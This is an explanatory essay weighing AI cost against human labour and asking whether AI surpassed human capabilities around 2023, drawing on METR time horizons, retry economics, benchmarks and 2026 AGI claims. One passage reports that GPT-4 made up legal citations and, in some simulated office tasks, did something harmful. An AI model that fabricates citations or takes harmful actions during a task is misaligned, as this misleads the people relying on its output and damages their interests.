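Suppose the best model costs $100 to run on a test. A year later, by these estimates, getting the same score would cost $10 to $20, but running the new best model would cost $300 to $1,800. A person's time would cost about the same, so compared with people, AI would be much cheaper for customers who are happy with last year's quality and more expensive for those who always buy the best model.

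Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from higher spending. On the PhD-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as the leading scores. Higher spending mattered much less on the mathematics and coding tests.

But the customer who pays $1,800 may be getting work that no AI could do a year earlier at any price. To compare the $1,800 with a person's pay, we need to know how much human work the AI's output replaces, and test scores don't measure that.

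### Measuring AI work in human hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, expresses AI performance in terms of human time. METR ran AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded or estimated how long skilled people needed for each. Agents usually succeed on tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail on those that take days. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate to find its *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

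Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and newer models have much longer ones.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for paid work. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons are four to six times shorter, and METR had too little data to measure them at 95 percent. METR also used only tasks that a program could score automatically, which excludes much of what people do for a living.

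### The hourly rate at the horizon

The horizon doesn't measure cost. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a measure that does in his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He divides the cost of running a model on a task at the model's horizon by the length of the task. A model that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task has a rate of $10 an hour. If horizons triple in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the rate stays the same. If the cost grows faster, the leading models are becoming less competitive with people on cost even as they improve.

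METR could not simply give Ord the costs, because it tests for the best a model can do and keeps spending until performance stops improving, sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. The lowest human cost on that chart was $120 an hour. The models' lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3.

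Hourly rates rose steeply when a model worked near its limit. Grok 4's rate rose from 40 cents to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a person. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. These rates are for attempts that fail half the time, so a success would cost about twice as much.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that the hourly cost of the best AI work is rising exponentially, and he concluded that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend. He acknowledged that the chart has only a few models, that he did not plot the rates against release dates, and that METR's price estimates for some OpenAI models were probably too high.

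Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees with Ord. It found that the ratio of the AI's cost to a person's cost at each model's horizon has not risen. If the person's wage is fixed, this ratio measures the same thing as Ord's hourly rate. Redwood also found that limiting the AI's spending to 1/32 of the human cost barely slows the growth of horizons. At a human wage of $120 an hour, that limit is $3.75 per hour of human work.

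They read METR's data differently partly because they look at different parts of the spending curve. Ord's most alarming figures come from near the top, where extra money buys very little. He marks the start of this flat part where 10 percent more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent. If the curve kept that slope, cutting spending tenfold would shorten the horizon by only about a fifth, which is a delay of a little over two months at a doubling time of seven months. The last bit of performance can therefore be very expensive while nearly the same performance is cheap. In that case, a spending limit would do little harm to the trend.

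This can't explain the whole disagreement. On Ord's chart o3 never costs less than $40 an hour, so a limit of $3.75 would rule it out. The trend can hold under Redwood's limit only if it shows up in other models or if o3 really cost much less than the chart shows. Ord suspected that the OpenAI prices were several times too high, which would favour Redwood. Redwood's comparison is also more direct evidence about relative cost, since Ord inferred a trend over time from the differences between models on one chart. The cost of AI work at the horizon, relative to the cost of human work, seems more likely to have stayed level than to have risen, but a model run at full effort can still cost more than a person.

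### How long a task is worth retrying?

An AI that fails half the time can still be good value, because a firm can run it again. How well this works depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple rule in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. The success rate then halves with each additional fixed amount of work, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

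Let h be the horizon in hours, t the length of the task, c the AI's cost per hour of human work attempted, and w the human wage per hour. The chance of success is 2^(−t/h), so a success takes 2^(t/h) attempts on average, and each attempt costs c × t. The person costs w × t. Retrying is cheaper than the person when

c × t × 2^(t/h) < w × t, or t < h × log2(w/c)

If a person earns $120 an hour and the AI costs $7.50 an hour, the person costs 16 times as much. The AI is then cheaper for tasks of up to log2(16) = 4 times its two-hour horizon, or 8 hours. The table shows how quickly this advantage disappears. One column adds the cost of reviewing every attempt, set at 24 percent of the person's cost, as in GDPval.

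| Task length | Chance of success | Average attempts | AI cost | AI cost with review | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 1.4 | $11 | $51 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 2 | $30 | $145 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 25% | 4 | $120 | $581 | $480 |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16 | $960 | $4,646 | $960 |
| 10 hours | 3% | 32 | $2,400 | $11,616 | $1,200 |

Lower AI prices raise the limit surprisingly little. Halving c to $3.75 raises it from 8 hours to 10, and a tenfold price cut would add less than 7 hours. Doubling the horizon doubles the limit to 16 hours, and a year of growth at METR's original pace would multiply the horizon by 3.3 and raise the limit to about 26 hours. With review included, the limit is about three and a half hours, and even a free AI would raise it only to just over four.

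Splitting the job into shorter pieces can get around the limit. Four two-hour pieces cost $581 with review, compared with $4,646 for AI to do an eight-hour task in one go and $960 for a person to do it. Splitting works only if somebody can check each piece before the next one starts, and dividing up the job also takes time.

### Failure rates that are not constant

Ord offered the half-life only as a rough description of METR's tasks, and he noticed at the time that people did not follow it. They succeeded at about 50 percent of tasks that took an hour and a half. For twelve-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, the half-life predicts a success rate of about 0.4 percent, but people succeeded more than 20 percent of the time.

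Ord has since withdrawn the rule for AI as well, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He accepts another researcher's analysis of the same data, which found that every model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. That analysis replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k, where k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if it declines. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

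With k at 0.6, long tasks succeed more often than the half-life rule predicts, so the limit in the worked example (without review) rises from 8 hours to about 20. Short tasks succeed less often, and the chance of failing a 15-minute task rises from 8 percent to 18 percent. The data also leave the reliability of agents on short tasks uncertain. Ord notes that this curve and the one METR uses fit about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task that a model completes 99 percent of the time.

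The declining failure rate may also be an illusion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of eight hours and the rest have a half-life of one hour. The average success rate is about 25 percent on 8-hour tasks and 12.5 percent on 16-hour tasks. Given the 8-hour result, the half-life rule predicts about 6 percent on 16-hour tasks. The agent therefore seems to get more reliable as it works, but only because nearly all of its successes are on the easier tasks.

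A 25 percent success rate suggests four attempts per success, or $240 for an 8-hour task. But the easy tasks take two attempts on average and the hard ones take 256, so retrying until success costs $7,740 on average, about eight times the person's $960. If a firm could recognise failures for free, giving up after two failed attempts and hiring the person would cost about $700 on average, so retrying is still worthwhile if the firm stops early.

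METR's data suggest that repeated attempts at a real task tend to have the same outcome. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when the same model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. An agent that has failed a task is therefore likely to fail it again.

Zhao used these repeated attempts to test whether failure rates decline within a task and found no evidence that they do. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results suggested that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. In the second release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its assumptions cannot be checked with METR's data. Zhao also acknowledges that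 AI assistants did much of the mathematics. The paper's main negative point is still sound, because the proof that different mixtures give the same curve does not depend on those assumptions.

Experiments that directly vary task length also disagree. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success often stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), some models did much worse than a constant rate predicts. One completed 12 percent of medium-length tasks when the predicted figure was about 29 percent. Three of the strongest models completed at least 79 percent of the longest tasks. The 8-hour limit is therefore only an illustration. To find its own limit, a firm would have to measure how its agents fail on its own work and how often a second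 attempt helps.

### When the AI bill is larger than the payroll

In 2026, press reports described an Nvidia team whose AI bill exceeded its salaries. They also said Uber had used up its AI budget for the year in four months, about three times the planned rate if it had planned to spend evenly. A firm's AI bill can rise while the price of AI work falls, because the bill also depends on how much the firm uses. If the price of a unit of AI work falls to a tenth and a firm uses thirty times as much, its bill triples. These reports therefore don't by themselves show that AI has become more expensive than people.

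Suppose an engineer costs $20,000 a month and runs up an AI bill of $25,000. At $7.50 per hour of human work attempted, the bill buys about 3,300 hours of attempts. If half succeed, the firm gets as much work as ten engineers do in a month, which would have cost it $200,000. At the $350 an hour that Ord calculated for o3, the same bill buys 71 hours of attempts and, at the same success rate, about $4,300 worth of successful work, far less than the firm paid.

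The savings also depend on someone checking the work. If review takes 24 percent as long as doing the job, 3,300 hours of attempts need about 800 hours of review. An engineer works about 160 hours a month, so one reviewing full-time could check about 670 hours of attempts, which would cost only $5,000. A bill five times that size would mean that automatic tests did most of the checking, nobody checked the work, or much of the computing was used for something else. Nvidia also develops AI models, and the computing used to train and test them doesn't replace anyone's hours of work.

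A firm may also buy work that it would never have paid a person to do, such as a third rewrite of a program that already runs. That work is worth less to the firm than the wages it would have cost, so the $200,000 in the example is probably too high. To judge whether Uber's spending was good value, we would need to know, as well as the size of the bill, what its 5,000 engineers produced with the tool that they would not have produced without it.

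## From cheap output to a verdict on human-level ability

Even if Uber knew exactly what its engineers had produced with their coding tool, that would show only whether the tool was good value, not whether it was more capable than an engineer. "Surpass human capabilities" is too vague to test until someone specifies which people the AI is compared with, what range of abilities the comparison covers, how reliably the AI must perform, and what help each side may use. For 2023, changing any one of these can change the answer from yes to no.

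### Four ways to change the answer

Whether an AI has surpassed humans depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. GPQA is a set of 448 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as biology, physics and chemistry, which a web search can't easily answer. According to Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), GPT-4 with a search tool got 41 percent of them right in 2023. That was better than clever people from other fields, who got 30.5 percent, but far behind experts in the right field, who got 72.5 percent.

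The range of abilities compared can matter as much. GPT-4 could passably discuss tax law, organic chemistry and Persian poetry in dozens of languages, which no single person can do. AI therefore surpassed humans in 2023 if the standard is one person's breadth, but GPT-4 was worse than the best specialist at nearly every task. It could not do cooking or plumbing at all.

Reliability changes the answer too. Researchers at Arizona State University tested GPT-4 on 600 problems that required it to plan how to stack blocks in a given order. About 34 percent of its plans were correct. That might help someone who can identify the correct plans, but it is useless to someone who has to carry out whatever plan the model produces. Newer models also look much weaker when they have to succeed more often. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts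 the length of task that AI can handle alone at 12 hours if half of its attempts may fail, and 70 minutes if only a fifth may.

A model's score also depends on the help it gets. GPT-4 solved 97 percent of a set of grade-school word problems when it could write and run code, but without such tools the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes. On ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, GPT-4 scored up to 69 percent, the version that took the puzzles as images scored at most 25 percent, and people scored 95 percent.

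The people in the comparison may also need tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a human baseline should include them, possibly even AI tools. They point out that we would learn little about whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids. In 2023 any office worker could use ChatGPT, and it is much harder for a model to outperform someone who is already using it.

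### The record for 2023

The Stanford AI Index compared AI with humans on nine kinds of task, using one benchmark and one human score for each. AI passed the human score in image classification in 2015, basic reading comprehension in 2017, answering questions about pictures in 2020, and judging which explanation best fits a situation in 2021. As of 2023 it still trailed on competition mathematics and on visual common sense, which requires answering a question about a picture and picking the right reason for the answer. The table adds some harder tests from the same survey.

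| Test | AI in 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 84.3% | 90% |
| Visual common sense (VCR) | 81.6 | 85 |
| Planning how to stack blocks (PlanBench) | 34.3% | no score given |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 41% | 72.5% (experts), 30.5% (non-experts) |
| Questions with pictures in six broad fields (MMMU) | 59.4% | 82.6% (experts) |
| Coloured-grid puzzles (ConceptARC) | 69% | 95% |

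The human column mixes very different people. The clearest case is the 90 percent for MATH. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who built the benchmark in 2021, gave 20 of its problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, three others got 13, 14 and 15, and the best two, one of whom had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, got 18, or 90 percent. AI scored 84.3 percent in 2023, higher than four of the six students and about one question in twenty below the best two.

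The human score for image classification came largely from the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more. He got about 5 percent wrong, even with five guesses per picture, and a second volunteer did much worse. AI beat the human score in 2015 partly because the categories were unusual. They included 120 breeds of dog, which anybody who hasn't studied them would find hard to tell apart.

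The Stanford AI Index's wording can also be generous to AI. In one test of whether models can infer what a character in a story believes, GPT-4 got 62 percent right when it had to work backwards from the character's behaviour, while people got 81 percent. The Index describes this as closely matching human performance.

### What happened to the gaps

AI has closed the gap with humans in mathematics. The best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 6.9 percent at its release in 2021 to 84.3 percent two years later, and AI has since moved on to problems that few professional mathematicians can solve. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

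Planning improved almost as fast. In September 2024 the Arizona State researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on the group's block-stacking problems, and it solved 97.8 percent of them. When they disguised the same problems by giving the actions and objects misleading names, its score fell to 52.8 percent. A person might also find the disguised version harder, but such a large drop suggests that o1-preview was not planning in a fully general way.

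At the end of 2023, AI trailed humans by 3.4 points on visual common sense, after gaining about six points in the previous year. Another year at that pace would have closed the gap.

Tests quickly become too easy under these conditions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors built a new exam, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), because models were scoring above 90 percent on a popular older one. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has helped write several exams that AI later passed.

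### The case that general intelligence had already arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their 2023 claim on breadth. Earlier AI systems did one job each, such as playing chess or diagnosing bacterial infections. They argue that the new language models are general in five respects: topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages, and the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples. The last is the strongest point, because engineers no longer have to foresee each task. They compare the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that was the first general-purpose electronic computer despite being slow and unreliable by later standards. An AI without any flaws, including the ones people have, would in their view be a superintelligence.

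Their claim is narrower than their title. It covers information tasks that people can pose in ordinary language and whose results they can measure, and it requires only competent performance. They also warn that a model which passes a law exam is not a qualified lawyer, because models are often trained closely on the kind of questions in the exam. A reader could accept all of this and still deny that AI had surpassed people in 2023, since a model can be competent at many tasks without being better than people at them.

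Morris and colleagues grade a system's performance separately from its breadth. They compare it only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would measure English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. The grades run from "Emerging" at the bottom through "Competent" (the median), "Expert" (the 90th percentile) and "Exceptional" (the 99th) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). A general AI earns a grade by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at "Emerging". The definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, fits "Exceptional", three grades higher.

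Informed people could disagree sharply about the same models in 2023 because they meant different things by AGI. In July 2023, in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, Baum and Villasenor discussed the superintelligent kind familiar from science fiction and thought it might still be far off. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought a much more modest kind had arrived, so both views could be right.

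In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI models against a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, memory, vision and speed. They took these abilities from a long-established psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, because it did not retain what it learned in conversations.

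The list's great advantage is that psychologists drew it up to describe people, long before anyone could know what language models would be good at. Weighting the abilities equally is only a convention, though, and GPT-5's score of 57 percent does not mean that it could do 57 percent of what people do. A person who could form no new memories would struggle in almost any job, however good they were at mathematics. But no plausible reweighting would make GPT-4 equal to an educated adult.

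### Does a general intelligence need every ability?

Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, the San Diego academics whose case for AGI Johnson describes, argue that general intelligence does not require a full set of abilities, since no individual person has one. We call each other intelligent after a conversation or a few examples of good work, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines by the same kind of evidence. They sort that evidence into three tiers, from everyday conversation through expert work to superhuman achievement, and argue that current models have reached the expert tier. They do not think general intelligence requires the superhuman tier, since hardly any person would reach it.

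One reply draws on the philosopher Ned Block's old thought experiment about a giant look-up table, a machine that stores a sensible answer to every possible conversation and retrieves the right one. The machine would behave impeccably but have no intelligence. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports made this kind of objection to Chen and colleagues' starting definition, under the post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026).

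A machine could in principle give good answers by looking them up in a table, so good answers do not strictly prove intelligence, but in practice they are still strong evidence of it. A table covering even a short conversation would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe, so a real machine that copes with new questions must be doing something else. The practical worry is partial memorisation, where a model has seen the test questions or similar ones. Researchers can check for that by writing new questions.

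A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues' standard concerns a single human-like intelligence, while a claim that AI has surpassed human capabilities concerns what people in general can do. A bright student is generally intelligent but has not surpassed humanity. Even if their argument is correct, it would not support the claim that AI surpassed human capabilities around 2023. It also relies on models that were much better than GPT-4.

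### Substitution and trust

Others won't call an AI human-level until it can replace people at work. OpenAI's charter uses this standard, which usefully ties the term to something people can measure. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value, and that law or custom may keep a system out of work it could do. They count what a system could do if deployed. That is fair for a definition of ability, but it removes a useful check, because demonstrations have often looked better than the finished product.

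Some definitions of AGI also require dependability. Marcus's definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, requires resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's. Manolo Remiddi, quoted in Entrepreneur, more bluntly defines AGI as "the point where you can trust the output without checking."

This standard links ability back to cost, because an AI that nobody needs to check would remove the review that makes up most of the price of a finished job. It is probably too strict, since employers check people's work as well. A fairer standard would be that an AI needs no more checking than a competent employee. GPT-4 fell well short of that, since it made up legal citations and, in about a fifth to a quarter of simulated office tasks, did something harmful.

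Long-running work demands more dependability. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one case, and many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months, but an exam probably would not have predicted those mistakes.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

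The argument flared up again on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied, according to Huxiu, that the term no longer affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual idea. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then wrote that AGI had arrived and, in the same post, that 400,000 more Nvidia chips were about to come into use. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

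The best evidence for them was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive puzzles without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 percent earlier in 2026. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that let it keep its private reasoning from one step to the next.

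The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to OpenAI's software and reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch. The headline goes too far. ARC Prize ran both tests and thinks they serve different purposes. The standard software is best for comparing companies' models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. People keep their train of thought between moves without special help, so the 99.9 percent seems to be the fairer figure for a comparison with people. Still, the change in memory made a 37-point difference, which shows how much a model's score can depend on the help it gets.

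This human baseline is better than most. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, chosen without regard to skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Excluding people who gave up makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat. Astra, at its highest setting, needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

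ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. ARC Prize had said before the result that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's score.

Commentators who looked at the same evidence reached different verdicts:

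- Analysts at the research firm Forrester called Astra an early form of competent AGI, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026) reports, while conceding that what it learns lasts for only one session and that it collaborates unreliably.
- The AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient. It took care to separate abilities that Astra lacks from abilities that nobody has tested.
- The education writer Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settled on "proto-AGI", because Astra had not shown itself superior at most economically valuable work.
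- Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, speaks of "jagged AGI", which is superhuman at some things and unreliable at others.

Huxiu concludes that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, since nobody would argue if it had. This is a poor argument, because people who define AGI differently will go on disagreeing however good the machines become. The analysts above hardly dispute Astra's test results. They mostly disagree about how much more it would have to do to count as AGI.

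### A proof and a driving lesson

The claims had grown by November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open for 167 years. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence in his post.

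Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Robots also can't match what an eight-year-old can do without training. Some of the replies collected in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reasonably point out that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that self-driving taxis already carry customers.

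LeCun's examples show that AI does not surpass people at everything and that it learns some physical skills slowly. They don't show that AI is generally inferior, just as being unable to drive wouldn't make a mathematician generally inferior. Musk makes the opposite mistake, because even a great proof is one achievement in one field. People also played a large part in that proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes researchers as still setting the agenda, supplying the initial strategies and interpreting the results.

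The unevenness shows up in ordinary use too. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and kept using a rival model. A week earlier, in *AI #196*, thezvi called AI remarkably bad at writing in the same post that reported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The judgment about writing is one reader's taste, but the combination would be odd if ability were a single scale.

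### Does AI do *most* of what people can do?

The fourth premise of the argument from cost requires the other three to be true of the same tasks, and those tasks to make up most of what people can do. Suppose AI is cheaper than people at 90 of 100 tasks and at least as good at 30. Then it is both cheaper and at least as good at only 20 to 30 of them.

In 2023 the overlap was small. It included labelling tweets, predicting protein shapes and arguably producing single marketing images, but probably not most translation or whole professional jobs.

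Morris and colleagues point out that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it is one is harder, and takes a broad set of tests, including new ones that the testers add as they go. The models of 2023 fail the first check, because ordinary people solve coloured-grid puzzles, keep track of a long project and notice that a file is corrupted, and GPT-4 did these things badly or not at all.

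"Most" is also imprecise. Morris and colleagues expect an AGI to pass a very high share of their tests, though probably not all, and decline to give a figure. The share also depends on how tasks or abilities are weighted. Svanberg and colleagues weighted tasks by pay, Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten mental abilities equally, and a parent might weight tasks by hours, which would give cooking and childcare a large share. None of these weightings would have given AI a majority in 2023, so the vagueness does not make the claim true. By late 2026 the choice of weights matters much more.

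### Two kinds of cherry-picking

People tend to compare AI with humans on tasks where AI has just become good. Text, images and protein structures dominate the cost comparisons of 2023 because those were the year's successes, and nobody published a price comparison for jobs that AI couldn't do. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task and AI is good at 100 of them. Someone who tests the 50 most promising and correctly finds that AI is good at 40 would report a success rate of 80 percent, when the true rate across all tasks is 10 percent.

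Researchers who build benchmarks often do the reverse and choose tasks that AI still does badly. The 2024 edition of the Stanford AI Index dropped 15 benchmarks, including the image, picture-question and English tests on which AI had already passed people, and added 18, most of them harder. ARC Prize designs its puzzles to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. A test of that kind will always show AI far behind at first, even if only a few gaps are left.

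Neither selection is dishonest, and both are useful for other purposes, but neither shows what share of human abilities AI has matched. Measuring that share requires a list written without AI in mind, such as the official US database of job duties or the psychologists' list of mental abilities, and a sample that includes the tasks AI is bad at. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's restriction to tasks with measurable results also leaves out much of what managers, nurses and teachers do, because that work has no agreed score.

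### Why a low price is not an ability

Even with a perfect sample of tasks, cheaper output wouldn't show that an AI is more capable than a person. The price of an AI's output depends on chips, electricity, competition and the provider's strategy. When OpenAI halves the price of a model, the model doesn't become more capable, just as a person doesn't get better at their job by taking a pay cut.

However, a low price can sometimes make up for a low success rate, and this is the strongest point in favour of the argument from cost. If an AI succeeds on average only once in 1,000 tries, 1,000 independent tries have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 5,000 tries have about a 99 percent chance. Someone who can afford that many tries and recognise a success has a system that solves the problem.

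Making many tries helps only if checking them is also cheap, and this works best in mathematics. The program Lean can check a formal proof line by line, so mathematicians did not have to read all 17.4 million lines of Alpöge and Claude's original proof to know that each step followed. (Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000, as thezvi reports.) An essay, a diagnosis or a business plan has no such checker, so someone has to read all 1,000 drafts that a thousand tries produce. Repeated tries by one model also tend to fail in the same way, so they help less than they would if each try were independent.

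When checking is expensive, whether worse work at a thousandth of the cost is the better choice depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose a machine translates a text for 6 cents and makes three errors, while a human translator charges $60 and makes one. If a reader only wants the gist and each error does $1 of harm, the total cost is $3.06 with the machine and $61 with the translator. If a company is translating a contract and each error costs $1,000, the totals are about $3,000 and $1,060. The totals are equal when an error costs about $30.

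The two translations are the same in both cases. If we consider only the translators, the human is more capable, but which one to hire depends on the customer. The machine produces a thousand times as many words per dollar in both cases, but that doesn't show which translator is more capable or which to hire.

### "That is all 'surpass' can mean in practice"

A practical person may find this too philosophical, since we can't observe ability directly, only work and its price. If a machine does work that is as good or better for less money, the customer will use it and the worker will lose the job. Insisting that the worker is still more capable in some deeper sense then seems like little more than consolation. Morris and colleagues, who want to define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it, would agree with at least the starting point of this argument.

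This reply is right for a single task. If a firm gets equal or better work for less money, even after paying for review, repair and occasional serious failures, it has no practical reason to prefer the person. But most cost comparisons from 2023 did not establish that the quality of the work was equal or better.

Including price in the meaning of "surpass" also gives strange results. Suppose an AI, a clerk in Zurich and a clerk in Dhaka all do a task equally well, but the AI costs $10, the Zurich clerk $40 and the Dhaka clerk $4. By the practical definition, the AI has surpassed the Zurich clerk but not the Dhaka clerk. If the Dhaka clerk's pay tripled, the AI would surpass that clerk too, without having improved.

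Astra's puzzles show the same problem in reverse. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, which comes to nearly $18 per completed game. Astra's best runs cost between $17,000 and $19,000, which would have paid for people to complete about 1,000 games, far more than the benchmark contains. Astra played better than the typical person, but because it cost much more, it has not surpassed people at these puzzles under the practical definition. That is hard to take seriously as a verdict on ability.

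ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a human brain uses to play a game, priced as electricity, costs less than a tenth of a cent. That is about 19,000 times less than the fee paid to people for attempting a game. Anyone who defines "surpass" by price would first have to choose which of these figures to count as the human cost.

The practical reply is about who will get the work, which can change whenever wages or prices do. But "AI surpassed human capabilities around 2023" sounds like a fact about AI itself, which would stay true at any price.
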